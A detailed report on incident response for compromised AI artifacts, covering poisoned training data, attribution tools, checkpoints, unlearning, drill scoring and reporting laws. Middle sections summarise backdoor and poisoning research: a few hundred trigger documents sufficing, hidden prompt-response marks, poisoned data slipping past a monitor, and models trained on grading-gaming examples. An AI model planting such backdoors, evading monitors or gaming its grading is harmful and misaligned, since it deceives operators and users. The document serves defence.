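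The contract should name an emergency contact who can answer technical questions at night and at weekends, since the Fable 5 order arrived on a Friday evening. Few suppliers will run a full drill with each of their thousands of customers, but a supplier may agree to a short annual test. In this test, the customer sends the emergency contact a fictional notice and asks which earlier versions the supplier could restore, how long that would take, and who would have to approve it.

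## When the compromised artifact is training data

When training data is poisoned, a supplier may have no clean earlier version to restore. Deleting the data does not undo what a model has learned from it.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 1.0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's target. A poisoned example with a target of 3 moves the weight to 2.0, and a clean example with a target of 0 then moves it back to 1.0. The poisoned example added 1.0, so an engineer who subtracts that step gets 0.0. But training on only the clean example would have given 0.5. Each step depends on the steps before it, so even a supplier that logged every change could not remove one example's effect by subtraction.

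### The recall of LAION-5B

The best documented recall of a public dataset, LAION-5B, concerned illegal images rather than an attack. The dataset is a list of links to web images, each with accompanying text, that developers used to train image generators. LAION (2023), the non-profit that published it, counted more than 5.85 billion entries. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to actual or likely child sexual abuse material.

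LAION withdrew the dataset that day, along with every accessible copy and derivative it knew of. It had heard about the finding from Bloomberg only a day earlier, and complained that Stanford had known for weeks or even months. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, 255 days after the withdrawal.

LAION could find the bad entries because it already had digests of the images. It had computed them in early 2023, after a study of how attackers might poison such datasets, to guard against someone replacing the image behind a link. LAION compared these digests with about 16 million from two child-protection organisations and with Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 links without anyone opening an image. It logged the last of these matches on 24 April, four months after the withdrawal.

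LAION could not delete other people's copies, so it asked holders to destroy them or remove every entry that the new version lacks. The new version leaves out about 65 million entries, most of them merely suspicious, so comparing the two versions does not reveal which few entries led to illegal images. LAION cannot check which holders destroyed or cleaned their copies.

The models were harder to deal with. Stanford recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time the dataset was reissued, but the removal did not affect existing copies.

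The reissue also made it harder to tell which version of the dataset a model was trained on. Hugging Face has a page for part of the cleaned dataset that lists models trained on it, including three Idefics models last updated in October 2023. The cleaned dataset did not exist until ten months later, so those models must have used the old one. An engineer tracing one of them back to its training data would find the cleaned dataset and might wrongly conclude that the model was unaffected. A publisher that reissues a dataset should give it a new address and leave a warning at the old one.

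### From a bad answer to the examples behind it

LAION's recall started from a list of bad items, but an investigator often has only a misbehaving model. Suppose the insurer's claims sorter approves every letter that mentions a certain garage, and the team wants to know which training examples caused this.

The quickest method is to search the training text for phrases from the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, whose training data is public. One OLMo model was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool first builds an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. It can then look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, and because each comparison halves the part left to search, about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

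The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and displays up to ten documents containing each. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. When an AI judge scored the first document the tool displayed on a scale from 0 to 3, the average was only 1.82. Small edits also break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks.

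#### Influence estimates

Influence methods estimate how far each training example pushed the model towards a particular answer, regardless of the example's wording. Training on an example nudges the model's weights up or down, in a pattern called a gradient. Suppose a model has three weights, and changing them by +2, −1 and 0 would make it more likely to approve the garage's letters. One training example pushes them by +1, −1 and 0. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, so this example pushes the model towards approval. Another pushes them by −1, 0 and +3, which gives −2, so it pushes the opposite way. The team ranks all the examples by this score and reads the highest-scoring ones first.

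This becomes expensive for models with billions of weights. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by computing gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers and compressing those gradients. Processing 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors, which would cost about $24 if each processor rents for $3 an hour.

The accuracy test used two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Given a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the method ranked the insecure one higher 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model. Guessing would give 50%. Even 86.5% is too low to pick out a handful of bad examples. On average, 13.5% of clean examples would rank above a bad one, or about 127,000 in a set of 939,343.

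The method is more useful for removing data in bulk. Reddy and colleagues removed the worst-scoring fifth of a large training set and trained several models on the rest. This cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and mostly preserved the models' abilities.

Tracing is also harder when many documents teach a model the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts so that they would know which documents were responsible. When a single document taught each fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right one first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than a tenth of its top 50 were correct. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An attacker who plants hundreds of similar documents creates the same difficulty.

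This happens partly because the usual calculation multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A phrase the model has learned well enough to predict with 99% confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth of what it otherwise would, and filler text outweighs it. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

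Ordinary keyword search also did well in their tests, because each invented fact had distinctive words. The insurer's team should therefore search for the garage's name before renting any graphics processors. But the search may miss some influential examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the most influential examples do not always state the fact in question.

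#### Having a language model read the candidates

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built a forensic tool for models that write code. The tool needs only the fine-tuning data and one reported bad answer.

1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in the answer and copies out the offending code.
2. A search program compares that code with each function in the training files. It compares meaning rather than spelling, so new variable names do not hide a match. It keeps the closest files.
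3. The language model reads those files and decides which of them do the same unsafe thing.

Most of the experiments mixed 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues report consistently high accuracy and few false positives across ten attacks, two of which they designed to evade the tool. The second step helps limit false positives, because a language model that wrongly flagged 1% of clean files would flag 800 if it checked them all, but only about two if it checked the 200 closest.

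The tool works only if the poisoned files contain the same unsafe code as the answer, which some attacks avoid. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in the training text, so searching the text for the response would find nothing. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough.

A drill could also use invented facts, as Yu and colleagues did. The organiser can write 50 differently worded notes about a fictional insurance product, add them to a copy of the call notes, fine-tune a small test model on that copy, and give the team one of the model's answers about the product. Trace completeness is the share of the planted notes that appear among the team's first 50 candidates.

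### When the supplier keeps its data secret

The insurer can search its own call notes, but most suppliers of commercial models do not publish their training data. Liu and colleagues' tool works for any model whose provider has the full data, so a supplier can run the search for a customer. The customer can send a suspicious phrase and ask how many documents contain it, when they entered the dataset and which models trained on them. The supplier can answer without sharing the documents, but the customer has to trust the answer. The contract should include the right to ask.

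Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers list the large public datasets they used, the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, and any AI models on the market that generated training data. They also state whether they used customers' data. They report data sizes only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text.

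Customers can use these summaries to judge whether a recall like LAION's might affect them, but the summaries are far too coarse for tracing poisoned data. The list of scraped domains covers only the top tenth by volume, or less for small companies, so it may omit an obscure site with a few hundred poisoned pages. The template also does not require digests or a list of documents, and a supplier could complete it honestly without knowing about the attack.

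The owner of a dataset can also use Bouaziz and colleagues' technique early on to hide a mark in the data. The owner adds examples that teach a secret response to a secret prompt, then later tries the prompt on a suspect model. In their experiments, the chance of a model not trained on the marked data giving such a result was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. After a recall, the owner could use this test to find models whose developers never disclosed using the data. Because the owner must poison its own dataset to do this, buyers should know about the mark.

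### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Until recently, many researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models would be safer because they learn from more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

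Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no noticeable difference. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected whether the backdoor worked. The insurer therefore cannot assume that a hundred thousand good call notes make a few hundred bad ones harmless.

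The experiments do not show how dangerous this is for a finished commercial model. Gibberish is easy to teach and does limited harm, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether the pretraining backdoors survive later safety training.

#### Poison that passes inspection

Screening data before training may not catch every bad example. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a deliberately one-sided test that training data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned.

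Testing a suspicious batch by training a spare model on it can also mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and no other prompts.

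In the first batch, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German and tends to credit the task. The ordinary lists show the task without the German, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for how much of the behaviour appears when someone uses the name:

1 / (1 + c/bad + c/(a + clean))

Here "bad" and "clean" are the numbers of examples of each kind, and a and c are constants that the researchers set to 50 and 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, the result is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises the result to 76%. This is close to the measured 72%, but because the constants are only illustrative, the match is not strong evidence for the explanation.

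The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, all under an instruction that invited this. Those examples alone led to harmful answers 6.7% of the time under the same instruction, and mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%. The models were small and the data was purpose-built, so nobody knows how common the effect is in practice. But a response team can easily allow for it by testing a suspicious batch together with clean examples of the same kind.

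#### Data written by a compromised model

The number lists work through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In one version, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although no list mentions them. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the student and the teacher to start from the same base model.

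*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of training a small adapter instead of the whole model. Clarke and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued. The effect still matters to companies like the insurer, because many of them fine-tune with adapters.

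Reading a compromised model's output is therefore not enough to show that the output is safe to train on. If the insurer trained a second model on the altered model's summaries of claims letters, it should check whether the two models share a base model, using its own records or the weight comparisons described earlier. If they do, it should discard the summaries and retrain the second model. If they don't, the second model is unlikely to have picked up bad behaviour through hidden signals in the summaries, but it could still have learned any that is visible in the text.

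### Going back to a checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, mainly so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes. A checkpoint can serve as the last known good version only if it was saved before the model first trained on the poisoned data.

Suppose a training run lasts 60 days and its data includes 250 poisoned documents, shuffled evenly. The documents divide the run into 251 stretches of equal average length, so training should reach the first poisoned document after about six hours on average. A checkpoint from the end of the first day has only a 1.5% chance of containing no poison, and even a clean one would save just one day of the 60.

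A developer might consider restarting from a later checkpoint that has seen some poisoned documents, but too few to work. By day 24 the model has seen about 100 of them, which was not enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Restarting there with the poison removed would save 24 days, but this is risky because their threshold comes from one kind of backdoor and another might need fewer documents.

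The prospects for recovery are much better if the poisoned data entered late in training, because developers train most models in stages and the later stages use far less data. Liu and colleagues report the amounts for one OLMo model.

| Where the poison was | Last clean checkpoint | Tokens to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Spread through the main training stage | None worth using | 4.6 trillion (100%) |
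| The middle stage | End of the main stage | 36 billion (0.8%) |
| The final stage, which teaches it to follow instructions | End of the middle stage | 1.6 billion (0.03%) |

The final stage takes more computing per token than the others, so the true saving is smaller than the figure in the last row, but still large. Developers should keep the checkpoint from the end of each stage for as long as the model is in use, and record which datasets went into which stage.

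### Retraining, in whole or in part

If no checkpoint is clean, the surest remedy is to remove the poison and retrain from scratch. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so Souly and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, would need about 2 × 10²² operations. A graphics processor performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 14,000 hours. A thousand of them could finish in 14 hours, at a cost of about $42,000 if each costs $3 an hour. The largest commercial models take at least a thousand times as much computing, and their training runs last weeks or months. Testing and safety training add to that.

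Retraining works only if the developer has found enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can teach the new model the same trigger. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and the team found 90% of them, the remaining 250 could be enough. Dropping everything from the suspect source is usually better than picking out individual documents. Reddy and colleagues' models lost little from doing without a fifth of their data, which suggests that developers can err on the side of deleting too much.

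#### Training in separate parts

A developer can prepare for compromised training data by dividing the data into shards and training a separate model on each. The models then vote on every answer. If a bad document turns up, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which with 20 shards is a twentieth of the work of retraining them all.

How the developer divides the data affects both how much retraining is needed and how likely the poison is to work. If the developer shuffles 250 poisoned documents evenly among 20 shards, each shard gets 12 or 13, and the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models to remove every trace. But 13 documents are probably too few to create a backdoor in any of them. If the developer instead keeps each supplier's data in its own shard, all the poison ends up in one shard and is quick to remove, because only one model has to be retrained.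 Until then, that model has been trained on all 250 poisoned documents, though the other 19 can outvote it.

The main disadvantage is that a language model trained on a twentieth of the data is much weaker, and having 20 such models vote does not make up for it. The idea is more practical for fine-tuning. The insurer could train one adapter on its call notes and another on letters bought from an outside supplier. If the letters turned out to be poisoned, it could remove the adapter trained on them the same day and leave the base model untouched.

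Anthropic has published research on confining dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's weights, so that developers can remove it after training. The method suits topics that developers know in advance they may want to remove. It would be harder to use against poisoned data, which nobody has labelled when training starts.

### Unlearning

Unlearning adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of certain data, ideally so that it matches a model retrained without that data (*Delta-Influence*, 2024). A simple method runs training in reverse on the bad examples, which makes the model less likely to reproduce them, and continues normal training on good ones to protect its other abilities. This can take hours, while full retraining takes weeks, so suppliers have a strong reason to want it to work.

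Unlearning is so far unreliable against poisoned data. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term, describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model. The methods were given only poisoned examples to forget, which is easier than a real incident, where investigators will have missed some poison and wrongly included some clean data.

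A model can stop reproducing poisoned text and still act on what it learned from that text. If a thousand poisoned letters taught the claims sorter to favour one garage, removing its ability to reproduce the letters may leave the preference in place. The model would still pass a test that only checks whether it can reproduce them.

Results are also mixed for image classifiers, which are much smaller. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied widely with the type of attack and its setting. One method kept a classifier accurate while removing 2,500 mislabelled images, but not while removing 5,000. Schoepf and Foster studied the more realistic case where investigators have found only some of the poisoned data. Their method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

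Suppliers may offer further training on clean data as another quick remedy. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been introduced. In one comparison of two backdoors, the one that faded faster at first was later the stronger.

A customer whose supplier offers either remedy should ask how often the trigger worked before and after the repair, including when it was reworded. If investigators have not found the trigger, nobody can measure this, so the supplier cannot show that the repair worked. The customer should treat the repaired model like any other version that may be compromised until the supplier delivers one trained without the poisoned data.

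## Setting time targets and scoring the drill

After a drill, an organisation has to decide whether its times were good enough. No standard or law appears to set a time limit for tracing or reverting an AI artifact. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closest, because it requires financial firms to set recovery times for their own systems, but the firms choose the figures. Many organisations have not yet set such times. In *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026), Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at Deloitte Italy observe that most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems, but far fewer have decided what to do on the day one is compromised.

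Security companies have offered their own figures. Zentera's *How to Respond to a Compromised Open-Weight Model* suggests 15 minutes for cutting off a model across a whole company. It calls this an internal benchmark, not an industry standard, and gives no measurements to support it. PurpleSec's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* also sets a response time of under 15 minutes for critical incidents.

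Zentera's 15 minutes also start at the decision to act, while a drill's contain clock starts when the report arrives. The insurer in the opening example would have met Zentera's target for both systems, since it switched off the claims sorter 15 minutes after matching the file and the call-centre tool 10 minutes after finding it. But its contain time was 2 hours 20 minutes, most of which it spent finding the second system.

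### How quickly software teams recover

Ordinary software offers a better starting point, because thousands of teams have reported how long they take to recover from a bad release. DORA, a Google research group unrelated to the EU law of the same acronym, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). One question asked how long they generally need to restore service after a release damages it.

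| Time to restore service | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under an hour | 21.3% |
| Under a day | 56.5% |
| Under a week | 84.5% |
| Under a month | 93.9% |

These are people's estimates of their usual performance, not timed recoveries. They are also the latest available, since DORA is not running a survey in 2026, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026).

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports times measured across more than 28 million automated jobs in September 2025. The typical team took 72 minutes to repair a failed build, 13% longer than a year before. The typical time on the main branch was 59 minutes, but companies with 21 to 50 employees took nearly three hours on that branch, while those with more than 1,000 took 47 minutes. A large company's target may therefore not suit a mid-sized one. A failed build usually stops a change before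 customers see it, so these times are a poor guide to how long it takes to restore a live service.

Both sets of figures describe an easier problem than a compromise. Engineers dealing with a bad release generally know which release caused the trouble and trust the one before it, but after a compromise they first have to find out which release is affected and whether they can trust an earlier one. A team that needs a day to undo an ordinary bad release is therefore unlikely to replace a compromised model in an hour.

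### Targets for each kind of artifact

The targets below are proposals based on the measurements in earlier sections. Nobody has published them as a standard, and no organisation has shown that it can meet them all. Each time is measured from when the report of a compromise arrives. The targets assume that the organisation keeps digests, parent records and deployment logs, that someone is on call, and that the report identifies the compromised artifact exactly.

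| Artifact | Contain | Trace | Restore | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned package | 2 h | 4 h | 24 h | Lockfiles and build logs cover every project |
| Downloaded model | 2 h | 8 h | 24 h, or a week for fine-tuned versions | A clean earlier version and the fine-tuning data are in storage |
| API model | 1 h | 4 h | 4 h, on a fallback | All requests pass through one gateway, and the fallback has passed its tests |
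| Embedding model | 1 h | 8 h | 24 h | No more than 100 million passages to process again |
| The organisation's own dataset | 4 h | 24 h | A week | Only fine-tuned models used it |
| A supplier's undisclosed training data | As for the model trained on it | No target | No target | The organisation can switch the model off |

The two-hour target for containing a package is based on two of the LiteLLM attacks. In October 2026 the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. In March the first report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If one attack followed both timings, a company that received the report immediately would have a little over three hours before the attacker tried stolen credentials. Two hours leaves some margin, but in that time the team has to isolate the machines and revoke the passwords and keys at risk.

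The best comparison for tracing a package is TanStack, which took about 70 minutes to scan its own 295 packages. A customer has more places to look, so four hours is a reasonable target, with laptops that were switched off listed separately. Reinstalling the previous version takes minutes, and most of the 24-hour target is for rebuilding machines. That target excludes replacing a signing certificate, for which OpenAI gave its Mac users a month.

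A downloaded model takes longer to trace because the team also has to find models derived from it and the outputs they produced. The trace target covers only where the artifact went. Investigating everything the attacker did takes longer, and even well-prepared responders need days to assemble a timeline from tens of thousands of pieces of evidence, according to the security training organisation SANS.

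Restoring the model within 24 hours is realistic if a clean version exists. Copying a 700-gigabyte model to 20 servers over one link takes just over three hours, and a trial on a small share of real work takes another hour. That leaves most of the day for choosing and testing the version. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o, a far larger service. The one-week target for fine-tuned versions has much less evidence to support it, because retraining time depends on the company's data and machines.

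A customer using a model through an API can block requests at its own gateway within minutes. It should not wait for the supplier to act, since one Fable 5 customer kept access for more than four and a half hours after the government's order. The four-hour target for moving to a fallback is an estimate, because nobody seems to have published a measured time for such a switch. It applies only to a fallback that has already passed the customer's tests. The drill should time the backward trace into the supplier's own systems separately.

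Rolling back an embedding model is limited by the time needed to reprocess its passages, which is about 14 hours for 100 million. Engineers therefore have to start by the sixth hour to leave four hours for testing. A company with 300 million passages would need about 42 hours for reprocessing alone, so it should keep a spare index or set a longer target.

If an organisation's own dataset is compromised, it has to stop any training under way on that data and switch off every model already trained on it. The trace is complete when the team has listed those models and identified the suspect source. The team does not need to find each bad example, because it can discard everything from that source and fine-tune again.

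#### Why undisclosed training data has only a containment target

A customer can reasonably promise a containment time because it can always stop using the model. But it cannot promise to trace poisoned data it has never seen, because even if the supplier can search that data, the customer doesn't control the search or its speed.

Restoration depends on the supplier too. If the poison entered early in training, the supplier may need weeks or months to train a clean model, and it may decide not to. The customer can switch to another company's model within hours, but that model may have learned from the same poisoned web pages. Without the second supplier's data, the customer can't show that it is back in a clean state. The customer should record the switch as "service resumed on a fallback" and leave the restore clock blank.

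Leaving a figure blank is more useful to managers than inventing one. They may accept the blank if the system sorts letters, but if it pays claims, the blank is a reason to buy a model whose supplier agrees to search its training data on request.

### What the legal deadlines cover

Several laws set deadlines after an incident, but these govern when a company must notify the authorities, not when it must have recovered.

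| Rule | Who reports | Deadlines | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Early warning 24 h after becoming aware, full notification at 72 h, final report later | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 h after classifying an incident as major and at most 24 h after becoming aware; an update 72 h after the first report; a final report a month after the update | In force since January 2025 |
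| EU NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport | Early warning 24 h after becoming aware, notification at 72 h, final report a month after that | In force through national laws |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 15 days for serious harm to health, rights or property | Voluntary |
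| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | At most 15 days | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | 72 h | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act, the newest of the laws in force, shows the difference between notification and recovery most clearly. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, so a manufacturer can spend three months producing the fix and still file that report on time. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

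Severe incidents include the introduction or execution of malicious code in a product, as TechTarget explains, so a compromised package inside commercial software could qualify. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), open-source software stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) must also report to the extent that they take part in development. Neither group has to finish its trace before reporting, and the Commission expects manufacturers to update their notifications as they learn more.

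Response plans may be out of date because the dates for AI-specific rules have moved. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes how the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in the summer of 2026. The postponement includes the duty to report serious incidents, according to the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* page by Latvia's central bank. PurpleSec's template lists a two-week AI Act report, but providers of high-risk systems do not have to file one yet. The code of practice for general-purpose models has separate deadlines, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) sets out.

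Once the duty applies, a deployer that cannot reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, takes on the provider's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. A drill that times providers' replies would show which of them are likely to miss the 24-hour limit.

The two American laws cover developers of the most advanced models, so they would not apply to the insurer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. New York's governor said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours from discovering the incident, according to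 the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A drill should not copy a legal time limit that starts when a team decides it has an incident. The team could investigate for a week before deciding, and the compromised model would be running all that time.

### A scored drill

Suppose the insurer runs a drill with a harmless marked copy of a model it has approved. The organiser plants 24 exact copies (14 on servers, 6 in container images and 4 on laptops), adds three decoys and makes two descendants. One descendant is a fine-tuned version on a test machine. The other is a quantised copy that runs the branch-office assistant and has no record of its parent.

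The organiser sets the pass mark before the drill. To pass, the team has to meet the three targets for a downloaded model and find every system in use and at least 90% of the exact copies.

| Time | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | The notice arrives in the security mailbox | All three start |
| 10:50 | An engineer opens it | |
| 11:05 | A search by digest finds the copies on servers, including the claims sorter's | |
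| 11:15 | The team blocks the digest and switches off the claims sorter | |
| 11:40 | A search of container images finds the letter-summary tool | |
| 11:50 | The team switches off the summary tool and reports that the model is contained | |
| 15:30 | The team hands in its final list | Trace stops: 5 h 30 min |
| 15:45 | The organiser compares the list with the answer key and points out the branch-office assistant | |
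| 15:55 | The team switches off the assistant | Contain stops: 5 h 55 min |
| 17:20 | The claims sorter and the summary tool pass their tests and return on the previous version | |
| Wednesday 09:40 | The assistant returns on a new quantised copy of the previous version | Restore stops: 23 h 40 min |

The team found all the copies on servers and in images, and two of the four on laptops. It also found the fine-tuned version but missed the quantised one. Its final list had 24 entries, including one decoy.

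| Measure | Result | Target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | 5 h 55 min | 2 h | Fail |
| Trace | 5 h 30 min | 8 h | Pass |
| Restore | 23 h 40 min | 24 h | Pass |
| Exact copies found | 22 of 24 (92%) | 90% | Pass |
| Systems in use found | 2 of 3 | All | Fail |
| Correct entries on the list | 23 of 24 (96%) | None set | |

The drill is a failure overall, although the team passed three of the five measures that had targets. The team left a compromised model answering staff for almost six hours while believing it had contained everything by 11:50. Without an answer key, the insurer would have recorded a containment time of 1 hour 50 minutes and a comfortable pass.

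The missing conversion record caused the longest delay, adding 4 hours and 5 minutes to containment. It probably also delayed full restoration by up to 16 hours, since the other two systems were back by 17:20. The unread mailbox caused a 50-minute delay. The insurer should therefore fix its conversion records before it pays for a faster alert system, and rerun the search for models that have neither a parent nor a download record.

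The same mistake could have reached a regulator. If this had been a real incident at a European insurer that classified it as major at noon, the first notification would have been due by 16:00. An insurer that sent the notification at 15:00 would have reported the model as contained while the assistant was still running it. The team should state what it has searched so far and send a correction when it finds more.

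### How little a few passes prove

If the insurer fixes its records and passes the next five drills, its managers will still have only weak evidence that it would almost certainly cope with a real incident.

Five straight passes show with 95% confidence only that a team's true pass rate is at least about 55%, by the same calculation as for the test letters. A team that fails 45% of its drills would still pass five in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

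| Passes in a row | Lowest pass rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Showing a pass rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 straight passes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With one failure, it takes 93 drills. At four drills a year, even 59 would take almost 15 years, by which time the staff and most of the systems would have changed. The calculation also assumes that the drills are equally hard and that the team's skill stays the same.

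The insurer can gather evidence faster by testing parts of the work separately. Somebody could plant one file a week and time the search for it, which would give 59 results in under 14 months. These results would cover only the search, so the insurer would still need occasional live rollbacks.

Recording how long each drill took also gives more information than recording only whether it passed. A team that restored service in 3, 4, 4.5, 6 and 7 hours across five drills has a larger margin under a 24-hour target than a team that took around 23 hours each time, though both passed every drill. The longest time is a better guide for planning than the average, but if a sixth drill is like the first five, it has a one-in-six chance of taking even longer.

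### Scores that look better than they should

Repeating the same scenario makes a team faster without making it better prepared, because people remember that the last planted copy was on the claims server and look there first. But DORA recommends comparing a service's performance with its own past, which requires some consistency between drills. The organiser can keep the service and the scoring rules the same while changing the kind of artifact, its hiding places and the person who chooses them.

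Starting the clocks late can make every measured time look shorter. If the insurer had started its clocks when the engineer opened the notice, its claimed containment time would have fallen from 1 hour and 50 minutes to 1 hour. The results would have left out the 50 minutes the notice sat unopened in the mailbox, and the insurer would have had no reason to fix that delay. The mail server's timestamp is a better starting point than anyone's memory of when the notice arrived.

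Teams also tend to call an incident resolved when they have only contained it. Netlify, for example, closed its notice about Fable 5 two weeks before the model returned. In a drill, the restore clock should keep running until the service has passed its tests and handled real work on the replacement.

Leaving suppliers out has a similar effect. Suppose the insurer searches its own systems in three hours, but its data-labelling company takes two days to say whether it used the same package. A three-hour score covers only the insurer's own work. The organiser should report both figures, because an attacker could steal the insurer's data from the supplier during those two days.

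A team can meet a containment target by switching off everything it owns, so the organiser should record how many healthy systems the team stopped and for how long. A fast response justifies stopping one healthy system for ten minutes, but not leaving a call centre without any tools for a day.

### Does a time target encourage hasty rollbacks?

A team working against a clock may restore the first old version it finds. Zentera warns that a hurried recall is when a second bad artifact gets through, and says that validating and rolling out a replacement takes days. DZone's *AI Incident Response Runbook* warns that an engineer who rushes a fix may destroy evidence, and it forbids any rollback until the team has saved the state of the system.

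Containment should have the tightest target because mistakes there are usually easy to undo. If the insurer wrongly switches off its claims sorter, staff sort letters by hand for a few hours. But if it restores a version that the attacker also changed, it may go on using a compromised model for months, with the model officially recorded as clean. The restore target should therefore leave enough time for the checks, and the clock should not stop until the team has finished them.

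The insurer can keep the two-hour containment target and still require a copy of the weights, settings and logs as evidence before anybody changes them. Copying even a large model's weights can take only minutes.

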